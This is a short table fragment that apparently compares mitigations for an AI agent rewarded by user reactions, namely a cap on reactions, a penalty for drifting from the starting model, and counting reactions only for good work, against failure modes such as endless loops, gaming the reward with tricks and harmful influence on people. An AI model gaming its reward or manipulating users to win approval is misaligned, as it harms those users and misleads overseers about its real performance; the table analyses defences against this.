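| Cap on reactions | Turns an endless loop into a delay | Limits the gain | Can prevent it if the work is worth doing without smiles |
| Penalty for departing from the starting model | Limits it | Limits it | Limits it, but doesn't target harmful influence |
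| Count reactions only when the work is good | Prevents it if the check requires a finished task | Prevents tricks that the check detects | No, but it can keep the agent working |
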